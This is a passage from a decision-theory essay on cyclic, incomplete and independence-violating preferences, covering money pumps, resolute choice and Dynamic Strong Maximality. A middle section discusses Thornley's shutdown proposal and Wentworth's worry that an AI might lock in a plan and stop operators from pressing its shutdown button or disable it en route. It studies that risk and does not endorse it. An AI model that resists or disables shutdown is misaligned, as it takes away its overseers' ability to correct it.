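In this example, Jay's preferences over plans also run in a cycle once we list all the plans. Three of them are well ordered, since never swapping is better than paying once, which is better than always swapping. But he could also plan to swap only if he draws A, or only if he draws A or B. Suppose he prefers one lottery to another whenever it improves one of the prizes and leaves the rest unchanged. Then swapping only after A is better than never swapping, swapping after A or B is better still, and always swapping is better than that. But always swapping is also worse than never swapping, which completes the cycle.

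In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) makes the strongest case for using the uncovered-choice rule with plans. She argues that if rationality can govern a whole series of choices, it could require agents with cyclic preferences not to end up, foreseeably, with a covered option. Jay would then sometimes have to choose the less preferred of two options. Thoma replies that the rule already requires something similar in a single choice. If all four outcomes were available at once, he would have to pick one even though he preferred another. Her argument gives resolute Jay a principled reason to avoid the fee, but it doesn't give him an ordering of plans, because the rule permits three plans without ranking them.

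### Why no single ordering fits his choices

Suppose Jay picks one of the three plans whenever all of them are available. Whichever he picks, there is a smaller menu on which his choice conflicts with it:

| Picked from the full menu | Smaller menu | Picked from the smaller menu |
|---|---|---|
| A | A or C | C |
| B | A or B | A |
| C | B or C | B |

An ordering that explains why he picks A from the full menu must rank A at least as high as C. But to explain why he takes C and finds A unacceptable when only those two are available, it must rank C above A. The other two rows fail for the same reason.

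He finds only one of the two options acceptable on each of the smaller menus, so we can't say that he regards A, B and C as tied and picks among them arbitrarily. If they were tied, he would find both options acceptable.

The smaller menus would be enough to make the point by themselves. A tree with a single choice between A and C is a menu of two plans, and there Jay's choice of plan is simply his choice of job. His choices in three such trees form the original circle, whatever he does in larger ones. He could avoid this by choosing A over C in the one-choice tree as well, but then he would no longer have the preferences we started with. (If he faced only one tree in his life, someone could always fit a utility function to the plan he carried out, but this would be true of any agent.)

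This conflict between menus differs from resolute choice's departure from separability. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) gives three conditions under which choosing among whole plans is subtree perfect. Roughly, this means that if you cut the chosen plans down to a later part of the tree, you get the plans you would have chosen for that part alone. Resolute Jay fails this test because his plan has him keep A at node 3, where he would take C if that were the whole tree. The resolute bettor in Jaffray's urn example also fails it, since he bets on black after heads but would bet on red if he faced that bet alone. Yet he may still have a complete and transitive ranking of plans, so failing the test doesn't show that an agent lacks one. The evidence that Jay lacks one comes from his choices on the small menus.

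One possible reply is that changing the menu can change what an agent believes about its options. Rabinowicz reports a proposal of this kind from Sobel, who distinguishes two kinds of preference. An agent's preferences *tout court* depend on how welcome each option would be given what the agent now believes. Its pairwise preferences are how it would rank two options on the supposition that one of them will come about. Pairwise preferences, unlike preferences *tout court*, can be cyclic, because each pair brings a different supposition, which may change what the agent expects from the options.

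Rabinowicz points out that the same treatment works for menus of any size. An agent of this kind has an ordering within every menu, so it also has one within every tree. Suppose that if the firm offered Jay only jobs A and C, he would take this as a sign that his chances of promotion in A were poor. He could then prefer C to A on that menu and A to C on a larger one, without being inconsistent within either. But "A with good chances of promotion" and "A with poor chances of promotion" are different prospects, and a single ordering could cover both, so Jay would never have had a cycle over fully described prospects.

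Gustafsson discusses a similar example that depends on values instead of beliefs. Someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only choices, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Gustafsson thinks it is reasonable to care about cowardice, so he counts staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one as different outcomes, and the preferences no longer form a cycle.

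These replies work only where the menu affects something the agent cares about. In the example, Jay prefers C to A because C pays much more, and it does so whatever else is on offer.

### Looking for an ordering beneath the cycle

Piper would deny that a resolute agent has cyclic preferences at all. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, she holds that to act resolutely is to act on one's genuine preferences, which preserves their transitivity. To keep to a plan, she argues, the agent must rank the plan above whatever it is now tempted to do, and apply that ranking consistently over time. It must also remember how both compare with binding itself in advance. An agent with a real disposition to keep its plans does this repeatedly, so its preferences are orderly on more than one occasion.

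Piper's example is Phoebe, who resolves to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital. When the time comes, she is inclined to pay a limousine service to take him, which would be less of a burden on her overall, although nothing has changed and she has learned nothing. Piper thinks Phoebe has a reason to drive him anyway, because keeping to her resolve preserves a unified and coherent self. This reason doesn't depend on maximising utility, so even if Piper is right, a resolute agent need only have ordered preferences and might still lack expected-utility coherence.

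But Phoebe ranked driving Timothy first when she made her resolution, and she can be faithful to that ranking later. Jay has no such ranking. He preferred C to A when he made his plan, and he still prefers C to A when he carries it out. Even if he remembers his preferences perfectly and applies them consistently, they will still form a cycle. To meet Piper's standard, he would have to give up one of his three preferences. This would be a demanding form of the revision account, since his new ranking would have to last.

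In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper discusses Gertrude, who seems to have cyclic preferences over ice cream flavours because she prefers each flavour to another for a different property, such as its taste or texture. Piper traces the apparent cycle to Gertrude's failure to rank the properties themselves. To reach an orderly ranking, Jay may likewise need to decide whether pay matters more than stimulation.

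Rabinowicz shows that cycles can arise even when an agent has ranked the properties, if the agent ignores small differences in the most important one. Suppose Jay puts pay first and uses stimulation only to break ties, but treats small differences in pay as ties. A and B then tie on pay, and he prefers A because it is more stimulating. For the same reason, he prefers B to C. But the gap in pay between A and C is too large to ignore, so he prefers C to A, which completes his original cycle. To get rid of it, he would also have to stop ignoring small differences in pay. He would then prefer C to B and B to A.

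Chrisoula Andreou, by contrast, defends cyclic preferences as rationally permissible. Her work suggests that Jay could have both cyclic preferences and an ordering, if "preference" can mean two things. An agent's preferences can be its responses when it compares options with each other, or they can be whatever properly guides its choices. Preferences in the first sense could be cyclic while those in the second are transitive.

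Andreou's 2023 book *Choosing Well*, which Thoma discusses, suggests one way to rank the plans. Andreou separates relational appraisals, which compare options, from categorial ones, which place an option in a class such as "poor", "good" or "great". She holds that an agent should not make a series of choices that lands it in a lower category than it could have reached. The order of the categories has no cycles, so if every plan led to an outcome in a definite category, ranking plans by category would give a complete and transitive ranking, with many ties.

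This works best for the case that Andreou discusses at length, Warren Quinn's self-torturer. He wears a device with many settings, and each step up brings him more money and a barely noticeable increase in pain. He always prefers the next setting to the one he is on, but he prefers the first setting to the last, which is agony. His pairwise preferences don't determine where he should stop. If some of the middle settings are good and the last ones are terrible, then judging by category, he should plan to stop somewhere in the middle. But the boundaries are vague, and no single step takes him clearly from a good setting to a merely okay one, so his ranking of plans to stop near a boundary may be indefinite.

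The categories help Jay less. If all three jobs are good, then A with a small fee is probably good too, so the categories don't rule out paying the fee. Andreou rules it out with a separate principle, which forbids ending up with an option that is worse than another in one respect and otherwise identical to it. The categories would separate the jobs if A were great and C okay. But Jay prefers C to A, and Thoma argues that someone who prefers an okay option to a great one has made a mistake in either the preference or the category. If Jay has made no such mistake, A, B and C tie in the categorial ranking, and he still follows his circular preferences when only two are on offer.

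## Ranking the plans when some options cannot be compared

Kay's preferences have gaps instead of a cycle. She prefers the seven-day holiday to the six-day one but can't rank either against the painting course. If she ranks plans by where they lead, her ranking has the same gaps, just as Jay's had the same cycle as his preferences. But Jay had no acceptable plan, because for every plan there was another he preferred. In any finite decision tree, Kay has at least one plan to which she prefers no other, and often several. She can't choose among these by preference alone, and a careless series of picks can leave her worse off.

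Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe an agent that holds A, prefers B+ to B, and has no preference between A and either of them. Its preferences allow it to swap A for B, then pay ten cents to trade B for B+, then swap B+ for A. It then holds A again but has ten cents less, and it can repeat the cycle.

The three philosophers leave the money pump unsolved, but they don't conclude that gaps are irrational. They suggest that an agent able to commit to plans might escape the pump.

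### How Dynamic Strong Maximality works

A rule that does this comes from Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The rule is called Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM. At every choice point, an agent that follows it goes through four steps:

1. It lists the plans it can still carry out.
2. It strikes out every plan to which it strictly prefers another on the list. If it is indifferent between a remaining plan and one it has struck out, it strikes out the remaining one too.
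3. It looks back to earlier choice points and strikes out any plan to which it then strictly preferred another acceptable plan.
4. It picks any plan that is left.

Suppose Kay has booked the six-day holiday. A travel company offers to exchange it for a place on the painting course. If she accepts, the company will offer to exchange the course for the seven-day holiday. If she declines, it will make no second offer. This is called a single-sweetening tree because it includes a slightly better version of one option. If Kay only traded for something she preferred to what she had, she would decline the course and go away for six days, although she could have had seven.

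With DSM, she first lists three plans, which lead to the six-day holiday, the course and the seven-day holiday. She rules out the plan for the six-day holiday because she prefers the seven-day one. She isn't indifferent between any of the plans and has no earlier choice point to look back to, so the other two remain. Both begin with accepting the course, so she accepts it. At the second offer, she compares the course with the seven-day holiday and prefers neither. Looking back, she finds no plan that she preferred to either of them. She may take either, even if she had intended to take the other, and she can't end up with the six-day holiday.

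Step 3 makes no difference in that tree, but it does in the earlier one, where Kay turned down the seven-day holiday and then had to choose between the course and the six-day holiday. Step 2 leaves both options, but step 3 rules out the six-day holiday, so she takes the course. Step 3 has to consider plans she can no longer follow, because the seven-day holiday is the only thing that counts against the six-day one.

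DSM therefore violates separability. Gustafsson's doubt about whether rationality requires Kay to keep to her plan applies equally to step 3. Petersen stresses that DSM never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, so it fits the conservative account of resolute choice.

The second half of step 2 comes from Bradley's (2015) *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. It makes no difference to Kay, whose preferences are transitive. If she is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Z to Y, she also prefers Z to X, so she has already struck out X. It matters for agents with intransitive gaps. Bradley requires only that their preferences be Suzumura consistent, which means that no circle of preferences and ties contains a strict preference. He proves that his rule always leaves something to choose if and only if this condition holds. Jay's preferences violate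 it, and DSM would strike out all four of his plans in the Upfront Money Pump.

Suzumura consistency is also necessary and sufficient for an agent to have a completion, a complete and transitive ranking that fills the gaps in its preferences without reversing any of them. Kay's preferences over the two holidays and the course have five completions, since the course can go above both holidays, level with the longer one, between them, level with the shorter one, or below both. Jay's preferences have none. Kay could therefore become coherent without changing her mind about anything, and in that sense she is closer to coherence than Jay is.

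### Why the rule avoids dominated plans

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, whatever series of offers it receives. The agent is opportunistic if, in addition, its preferences never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

Under certainty, a Suzumura consistent agent that follows Bradley's rule is unexploitable even if it is myopic. Forcing the agent into a loss would take a series of swaps, each to something it strictly preferred, that left it with something worse than it had at the start. Its preferences would then form a circle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. The ten-cent pump doesn't force the agent into a loss, because the agent could have kept A.

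Making the agent opportunistic as well requires DSM. The idea of the proof has two parts, and it is simplest for an agent that has transitive preferences and knows the whole tree.

If a plan is acceptable at the start, it stays acceptable for as long as the agent can follow it, because moving through the tree only removes plans and never adds a better one.

Conversely, if DSM permits a plan at some later point, that plan was acceptable at the start. Suppose instead that the agent preferred a second plan to it at the start. The agent may have preferred a third plan to the second, and so on, but the tree has finitely many plans and the preferences don't run in a circle, so the chain stops at a plan to which the agent preferred no other. By transitivity, the agent preferred that last plan to the first, so step 3 would have struck out the first.

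Together these mean that the agent can reconsider at every step and still reach only outcomes that no plan in the original tree could have improved on. It doesn't need willpower to do this, but it does need to remember, or know in some other way, which outcomes it could have had.

Chance events complicate the proof. Petersen represents an agent with gaps by a set of utility functions that agree wherever the agent has a preference. A plan's value on each function is its probability-weighted average over the ways the chance event could turn out. The same result then holds if the agent's preferences stay fixed and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The second condition fails when, for example, somebody predicts the agent's plans and acts on the prediction. Petersen covers these cases with a version in which the agent reasons back from the end of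 the tree. Wherever it finds several acceptable options, it solves the rest of the tree once for each and compares the solutions. DSM guarantees opportunism under this procedure, but Bradley's rule alone doesn't.

For resolute agents the guarantee is immediate. They pick a plan that nothing beats at the start and carry it out.

None of these procedures needs a complete ranking. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* shows more generally that backward induction can find the acceptable plans under some rules that leave options unranked. So an agent's ability to plan ahead is no evidence that it has completed its ranking. According to the PhilPeople abstract of Petersen's later work on the problem, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, doubts about completeness can conflict with the demand for consistency over time even in ordinary problems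 where the agent's preferences don't change.

### Does the agent complete its preferences at the start?

Petersen had in mind the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to build AI systems with preferential gaps between futures in which people shut them down at different times, so that the systems won't spend effort on hastening or preventing shutdown. The proposal would fail if competent agents lost their gaps. Petersen therefore considers whether an agent that follows DSM might, over many choices, come to act as though it had complete preferences. This is the worry about trammelling, the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice.

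In a section written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree or has beliefs about every form the tree might take. He concedes that options the agent never considered can cause some trammelling, and sets a limit on how much. Once Kay has turned down the seven-day holiday, we can predict that she will choose the course over the six-day holiday, as if she preferred the course. But the six-day holiday was never acceptable in this tree, so she has lost nothing she could have chosen at the outset. Petersen and Chen compare her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we know which it will reach, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

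John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that this defines the problem away. As he understands DSM, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so in his view DSM just "frontloads all the trammelling". He thought that if we can deny trammelling because we couldn't predict the plan, we could also deny it for an agent whose preferences gradually become complete, as long as we can't tell which complete preferences it will end up with.

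Wentworth thought the difference between what an agent must do and what it happens to do was unimportant for shutdown. Suppose somebody presses the shutdown button under one permissible plan and nobody does under another. He pictured an agent that picks one of these plans and then prevents its operators from changing the result. An agent that tries to stop people from pressing its button is dangerous, even if it could just as well have picked the other plan. He offered this argument tentatively, and said he didn't know how to solve the shutdown problem even with stable gaps.

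Petersen replied that the set of permissible plans is the same size as before, and that a single pick doesn't reveal a preference. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A, has a gap between B and each of them, and picks B from {A, A+, B}. We can't conclude that it prefers B to A+, because it might pick A+ if we made the same offer again. We also can't conclude that it is indifferent between them, because then it would have to prefer B to A, and it doesn't. Choosing a plan at the start is the same kind of choice, so the agent still has its gaps after it picks one.

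Petersen also explained why the permissible set matters for Thornley's proposal. An agent with only one best future has a reason to make that future more likely, and so perhaps a reason to interfere with the button. Petersen argued that an agent that finds several futures permissible doesn't mind how probability is spread among them. But Petersen agreed with Wentworth that this isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal adds conditions on how the agent chooses between lotteries, and Petersen had not yet worked out how they combine with DSM.

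Another participant in the discussion pointed out that in the single-sweetening tree, DSM requires Kay to accept the course when the company first offers it, even though she has no preference between the course and the six-day holiday. An AI system that behaved like this might reliably bring about one of two futures it can't compare, because it has to pass through that one to reach a better version of the other. Petersen answered that both the course and the seven-day holiday are still open, and Kay has no reason to make either more likely. That is true of where she ends up, but it doesn't remove the worry about what she does on the way, which may be the part that matters if passing through one of the states involves disabling a shutdown button.

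Wentworth then described the gaps as a disagreement between two subagents, one that wants the button pressed and one that wants it unpressed. They might bargain before the first choice, each giving way where it has little to lose, and the plan the agent locks in would then just be the result of their bargain. Petersen answered that an agent with gaps need not be a committee of subagents. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell argue separately that such an agent would commit in advance to a bargain like this, but the issue here is only what follows from choosing a plan.

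Petersen is right that picking a plan does not give the agent a complete preference over plans, because a complete preference must also cover the plans she passed over, and picking one does not settle those comparisons. Wentworth is right that once Kay has picked a plan, everything she does in that tree fits one of her completions. In a tree without chance events, this follows from the definition of an acceptable plan as one to which she prefers nothing, since she could then fill in the gaps in her preferences so that this plan ranks at the top. But a completion only has to be an ordering, and the prediction about advanced AI concerns agents that maximise expected utility, so Wentworth's side needs a stronger result to support it.

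### One weight behind every efficient plan

Suppose Kay's preferences are represented by two utility functions, u₁, which measures how good an outcome is for her time with her children, and u₂, which measures how good it is for her painting. She prefers one outcome to another if it scores at least as high on both functions and higher on one. If each outcome scores higher than the other on one function, she has a gap between them. On each function, a plan that involves chance gets the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' scores.

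Every plan then has a pair of scores (u₁, u₂). A plan is efficient if no other plan scores higher on one and at least as high on the other. DSM permits exactly the efficient plans at the start.

An expected-utility maximiser with the same two concerns would fix a weight w between 0 and 1 and rank plans by

w · u₁ + (1 − w) · u₂.

If Kay can randomise between plans, then whichever efficient plan she picks, there is a weight that makes it best.

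To see why, we can plot each plan as a point on a graph, with u₁ on the horizontal axis and u₂ on the vertical. Kay can reach any point on the straight line between two plans by tossing a suitably weighted coin to choose between them. The points she can reach therefore form a convex region, one with no dents in its boundary. If a plan P is efficient, Kay can't reach any of the points that beat it on both scores, which lie above it and to its right. These points also form a convex region. We can draw a straight line between two convex regions that don't overlap, and here it must pass through P. This is the supporting hyperplane theorem in two dimensions. The line can't slope upwards, because it would cut through the points that beat P. All points on it therefore have the same weighted sum, for some w between 0 and 1, and every point Kay can reach lies on or below it, so no available plan has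 a higher weighted sum than P.

This takes the case for coherence well beyond Wentworth's original remark. An agent satisfying all four axioms might have chosen Kay's plan. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents* cited a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that also supports this case. Suppose every member of a group has a utility function, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. If the group maximises expected utility, its utility function must be a linear combination of theirs. So if Kay maximised expected utility in a way that respected both of her concerns, she would have to weight them and add them up.

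The result depends on randomising. Suppose there are only three plans, with scores (4,0), (1,1) and (0,4). None of them beats another on both counts, so without randomising DSM permits all three. But no weight makes (1,1) best, because its weighted score is always 1 and at least one of the other plans always scores 2 or more. If Kay can choose between the other two by tossing a fair coin, her average score is (2,2), which beats (1,1) on both counts, so DSM rules out (1,1).

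Not everyone accepts that last step, since Kay would then prefer the coin toss to (1,1) although she prefers neither of its possible results to (1,1). *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this. It allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom is incompatible with independence for an agent whose preferences have gaps over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes. Someone who keeps the axiom and gives up independence can let Kay choose (1,1), and then no weight will fit her choice.

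A similar dispute concerns plans that contain chance events. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes holds the holiday voucher and which holds the course voucher. The organiser then adds a small bonus to the left envelope. Both envelopes give Kay the same chance of each voucher, so the bonus gives the left one a higher average on both utilities. But however the coin landed, she has no preference between the contents, because she would be comparing a holiday and a bonus with a course, or a course and a bonus with a holiday.

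Bales and colleagues hold that an act is permissible if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives. On this view, Kay may take the right envelope. They therefore reject prospectism, a theory by the philosopher Caspar Hare that evaluates options by the possible completions of an agent's preferences. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the opposite view, that Kay must prefer a gamble that gives her the same chances of outcomes she likes better. The weighted-sum result requires this second view, because taking the right envelope isn't best under any weight.

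### Two trees, planned apart and together

Even if we grant the averaging, we have so far found a weight for only one plan. The weights behind an agent's different plans might differ, which is why it matters how much of the future a plan covers.

Suppose Kay will face two decision trees. In the spring, tree 1 offers her a choice between (4,0), (3,3) and (0,4). In the autumn, tree 2 offers her (10,0) or (0,1). Her choice in one tree doesn't affect her options in the other.

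If she plans for the spring alone, she may choose (3,3). At weight w, the three options score 4w, 3 and 4(1 − w), so (3,3) is best if w is between 1/4 and 3/4.

If she plans for the autumn alone, she may choose (0,1). The options score 10w and 1 − w, so (0,1) is best only if w is at most 1/11.

Each of Kay's choices is consistent with maximising expected utility, but no single maximiser would make both. If her utilities add up across the two trees, her choices give her a total of (3,4). She could have had (10,4) by taking (0,4) in the spring and (10,0) in the autumn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems well suited to a person's concerns but the series of choices serves those concerns badly.

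She lost out because she traded one concern for the other at different rates. In the spring, she gave up one unit of painting for three units of time with her children by choosing (3,3) over (0,4). In the autumn, she gave up ten units of time with her children for one unit of painting. The two trades together left her with the same amount of painting and seven fewer units of time with her children.

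If she plans for both trees at once, she has six plans to compare:

| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Weights that make the total best |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | (10,0) | (14,0) | 3/4 to 1 |
| (3,3) | (10,0) | (13,3) | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| (0,4) | (10,0) | (10,4) | 1/11 to 1/4 |
| (0,4) | (0,1) | (0,5) | 0 to 1/11 |
| (3,3) | (0,1) | (3,4) | None, because (10,4) dominates it |
| (4,0) | (0,1) | (4,1) | None, because (13,3) dominates it |

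DSM rules out the last two. If Kay then takes (3,3) in the spring, she has to take (10,0) in the autumn, because taking (0,1) would bring her to (3,4), which is ruled out. She has no preference between (13,3) and (3,4), and if she had planned only for tree 2, she could have taken either option. Someone who watched only her autumn choice might think she had acquired a preference. If she takes (4,0) in the spring, she again has to take (10,0) in the autumn. She still has two permissible options in the autumn only if she takes (0,4) in the spring.

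The pattern holds for any number of trees, as long as utilities add up across trees and the choices in one tree don't limit those in another. A plan's weighted sum is the total of its weighted sums in each tree, so the whole plan is best at a given weight only if each part is best at that weight. If Kay picks an efficient plan for everything, with randomising allowed, she commits herself to one rate of exchange between her children and her painting wherever the plan applies. Each new tree can narrow the range of rates that fits what she does. If such a plan covered her whole life, a single expected-utility maximiser could have made all the choices she made in carrying it out.

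The totals in the table depend on a substantial assumption, that the values can be added up. If Kay got less out of a second period of painting because she had already had one, the totals would be wrong, and she might reasonably trade at different rates in spring and autumn. The plan as a whole would still have a weight, but we couldn't apply it to each tree separately.

Planning more widely also doesn't give Kay a complete preference over plans. At the start, (14,0), (13,3), (10,4) and (0,5) are all permissible, and no single weight makes all four best. An expected-utility maximiser with a weight of 1/2 would score them at 7, 8, 7 and 2.5, and would accept only (13,3). With a weight of 1/4, it would be indifferent between (13,3) and (10,4), so slightly improving (10,4) to (10.1,4) would make it prefer the improved plan. Kay would still have no preference after that improvement, because she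 has a gap between these plans, as she does between the holiday and the course.

The example also shows that Petersen's reply to Wentworth about probability was too strong, at least for an agent that averages its utilities. A gamble with an even chance of (14,0) and (0,5) has average scores of 7 and 2.5. Kay prefers (13,3) to this gamble, although she doesn't prefer (13,3) to either plan in it. So she can find several plans permissible and still care how probability is spread among them. A designer who wants a system that doesn't care would need a different rule for lotteries.

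Kay's situation may resemble what psychologists call "coherent arbitrariness", in which someone puts a more or less arbitrary value on something and then makes further judgments that are consistent with it. *Choices without preferences* (2025) includes this among several apparent anomalies that make more sense if rational people can have incomplete preferences. Kay could settle on (13,3) without any reason to favour it over (10,4), and from then on make only choices that fit a weight between 1/4 and 3/4. If she faced the same two trees the following year, she could settle on (10,4) instead and keep just as consistently to a different rate.

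## Ranking the plans when independence fails

Some agents can rank every plan from the start. Suppose Ray prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. (If he doesn't win, he gets nothing.) He violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each.

Economists call this the common ratio effect, because the two chances of winning have the same ratio in both pairs. An expected-utility maximiser can't have these preferences. If we set u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($3,000) > 0.8 · u($4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 · u($3,000) > 0.2 · u($4,000), which contradicts the second preference.

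Rank-dependent utility is a theory that allows both preferences. To value a lottery, Ray starts from its worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, he adds the size of the step multiplied by w(p), where p is his chance of doing at least that well. We can let him value money in proportion to its amount, so that his attitude to risk comes entirely from w, and use a curve proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec, with its parameter set to 0.65:

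w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65).

| Lottery | w(p) | Value to Ray |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 1 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.686 | 2,743 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.256 | 1,024 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.290 | 871 |

Ray will give up $1,000 of the prize to go from an 80% chance to certainty, which adds 0.314 to the weight, but not to go from 20% to 25%, which adds only 0.034.

Since every lottery has a number, Ray's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive. Every plan leads to a lottery, so his ranking of plans is complete and transitive too. He therefore meets the weaker standard of coherence over plans before he resolves to do anything.

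### The plan Ray would abandon

Now suppose Ray has to wait for a chance event before he chooses. There is a 75% chance that he gets nothing and a 25% chance that he gets to choose between $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000.

If he plans to take the $3,000, he has a 25% chance of $3,000, which he values at 871. If he plans to gamble, he has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of $4,000, which he values at 1,024. So the best plan at the start is to gamble. But if he gets to choose, he will want to take the $3,000, because he will value the 80% chance of $4,000 at only 2,743. His tastes won't have changed, and he will have learned only that he gets to choose, which his plan already allowed for.

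Abandoning the plan is worse if Ray has given something up for it. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes a tree of McClennen's with an extra option at the start. We can add a similar option to Ray's tree by letting him accept, before the chance event, an offer that pays $3,001 if the event goes his way and $1 if it doesn't. He values this offer at 872.

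Naive Ray declines the offer because he plans to gamble, but then takes the $3,000 if he gets the chance. Whatever happens, he ends up with a dollar less than the offer would have paid. Sophisticated Ray foresees that he would take the $3,000, so he compares 871 with 872 and accepts the offer. Resolute Ray declines the offer and gambles, so he gets the lottery he ranked highest.

Resoluteness only has to keep Ray to his best plan. It would have had to do more for Jay, who had no best plan.

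### Counting the branch that was not taken

Machina's way of doing this is to have the agent put the untaken branch back into the lottery before valuing it. When Ray gets to choose, he still counts the 75% chance of nothing, although he has escaped it. If V is the value he puts on a whole lottery, he ranks each option Z by

V(nothing with probability 0.75, Z with probability 0.25).

This again gives him 1,024 for gambling and 871 for taking the money, so he gambles. The method follows from Machina's view that a risk someone has borne still matters.

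Lotito treats this method as substantially equivalent to McClennen's resolute choice, though McClennen's agent may have to choose something it would rather not.

Under both proposals, Ray's choice depends on what the untaken branch would have paid. Suppose that branch pays $3,000 instead of nothing. Planning to take the money now guarantees him $3,000. Planning to gamble gives him a 20% chance of $4,000, a 75% chance of $3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing, which he values at

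3,000 · w(0.95) + 1,000 · w(0.20) ≈ 2,595 + 256 = 2,851.

So he takes the money. He has the same two options after the event as before, but now chooses differently because of what he would have received if the event had gone the other way.

An example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa makes this seem odd. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a fixed prize. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asked whether your choice after drawing a white ball would depend on the prize for an orange one, and whether the choice you would announce before the draw would differ from the one you would make after it. If you answer no to both questions for every possible prize, your preferences satisfy independence in this case. Lotito reports that people choosing between the equivalent lotteries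 most often favour the $1 million if an orange ball would also pay $1 million, and the gamble if it would pay nothing. A resolute agent with these preferences makes the choice it announced, so its choice after drawing a white ball depends on the orange prize. A naive agent makes the same choice after drawing a white ball whatever the orange prize, so for one of the two prizes it departs from the choice it announced.

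McClennen's analysis explains why an agent like Ray has to give something up. It uses three conditions:

- **Reduction:** the agent ranks plans by the lotteries they lead to.
- **Dynamic consistency:** the plans it finds acceptable at the start are the ones it finds acceptable later.
- **Separability:** at each choice point, it chooses as it would if the tree began there.

Together, separability, dynamic consistency and reduction imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, and a chance event may give it a choice between them. By separability, it chooses X if that choice arises. By dynamic consistency, it must have preferred, at the start, the plan of choosing X to the plan of choosing Y. By reduction, it then prefers the lottery that mixes X with whatever is on the other branch to the lottery that mixes Y with the same thing.

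| Way of choosing | Condition given up | What Ray does if he gets to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | Plans to gamble, then takes $3,000 |
| Sophisticated | Reduction | Plans to take $3,000 and does |
| Resolute | Separability | Plans to gamble and does |

The table is for the tree without the early offer.

If Ray gives up separability, his behaviour depends on when his plan begins as well as on how he ranks lotteries. If he first hears about the choice after the chance event, he has no earlier plan to keep to, and he takes the $3,000. If he planned for it beforehand, he gambles. This dependence on timing is awkward for Machina's proposal in particular, because Ray has been running risks all his life and it isn't obvious which of them he should still count.

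### Giving up the plan instead

Karni and Safra (1990), in *Behaviorally consistent optimal stopping rules*, use a version of sophisticated choice. They treat the agent as a collection of players, one at each choice point. Each player chooses what it judges best, given what the later players will do. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Karni and Safra call the resulting behaviour "behavioural consistency". They think an agent deceives itself if it adopts a plan that it can foresee abandoning.

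In Ray's tree, the later player would take the $3,000, so the earlier one can't count on the gamble. Ray still ranks the lotteries as before, but this ranking no longer determines which plan he follows. If he made a single choice between the two lotteries, he would take the 20% chance of $4,000. In the tree he ends up with the 25% chance of $3,000, so he would pay to bind himself to the gamble.

He would also turn down free information. Suppose he can commit to an option now or wait, at no cost, until he learns how the chance event turned out. If he commits now, he can have the lottery he values at 1,024. If he waits, he will take the $3,000, which is worth 871 to him now, so he prefers to commit. Machina counted this against sophisticated choice, but Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, argues that it has a simple rationale, because turning down the information also limits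 what the agent can do later. Ray wouldn't mind learning how the event turned out if he couldn't change his choice afterward.

Siniscalchi also shows that we can describe this behaviour without dividing a person into several selves, by looking at how the agent ranks whole decision trees, including trees with some options removed. Sophisticated Ray is indifferent between a tree that offers both options after the event and one that offers only the $3,000, because he would take the $3,000 in either. He prefers a tree that offers only the gamble to either of those trees. Resolute Ray is indifferent between the tree with both options and the tree with only the gamble. Each can rank the trees, but only resolute Ray follows the plan that leads to his favourite lottery.

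*Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* describes Karni and Safra as giving up dynamic consistency, while Lotito says that sophisticated agents keep it. This disagreement is about what the term means, since a sophisticated agent carries out whatever plan it adopts but might not adopt the plan it ranked highest.

### Checking a plan one branch at a time

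Resolute Ray has to find his best plan before he can keep to it. Jaffray warns that comparing every plan directly may be unworkable even in decision trees of moderate size. Ray could instead start with some plan and check, for each branch, whether changing only that branch would improve the plan, but this shortcut can leave him with a plan that isn't his best.

Suppose he tosses a fair coin and, whichever way it lands, can choose between $2,700 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000.

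| Plan | Lottery | Value to Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Take the money either way | $2,700 for certain | 2,700 |
| Gamble on one side only | 40% chance of $4,000, 50% chance of $2,700, 10% chance of nothing | 2,647 |
| Gamble either way | 80% chance of $4,000 | 2,743 |

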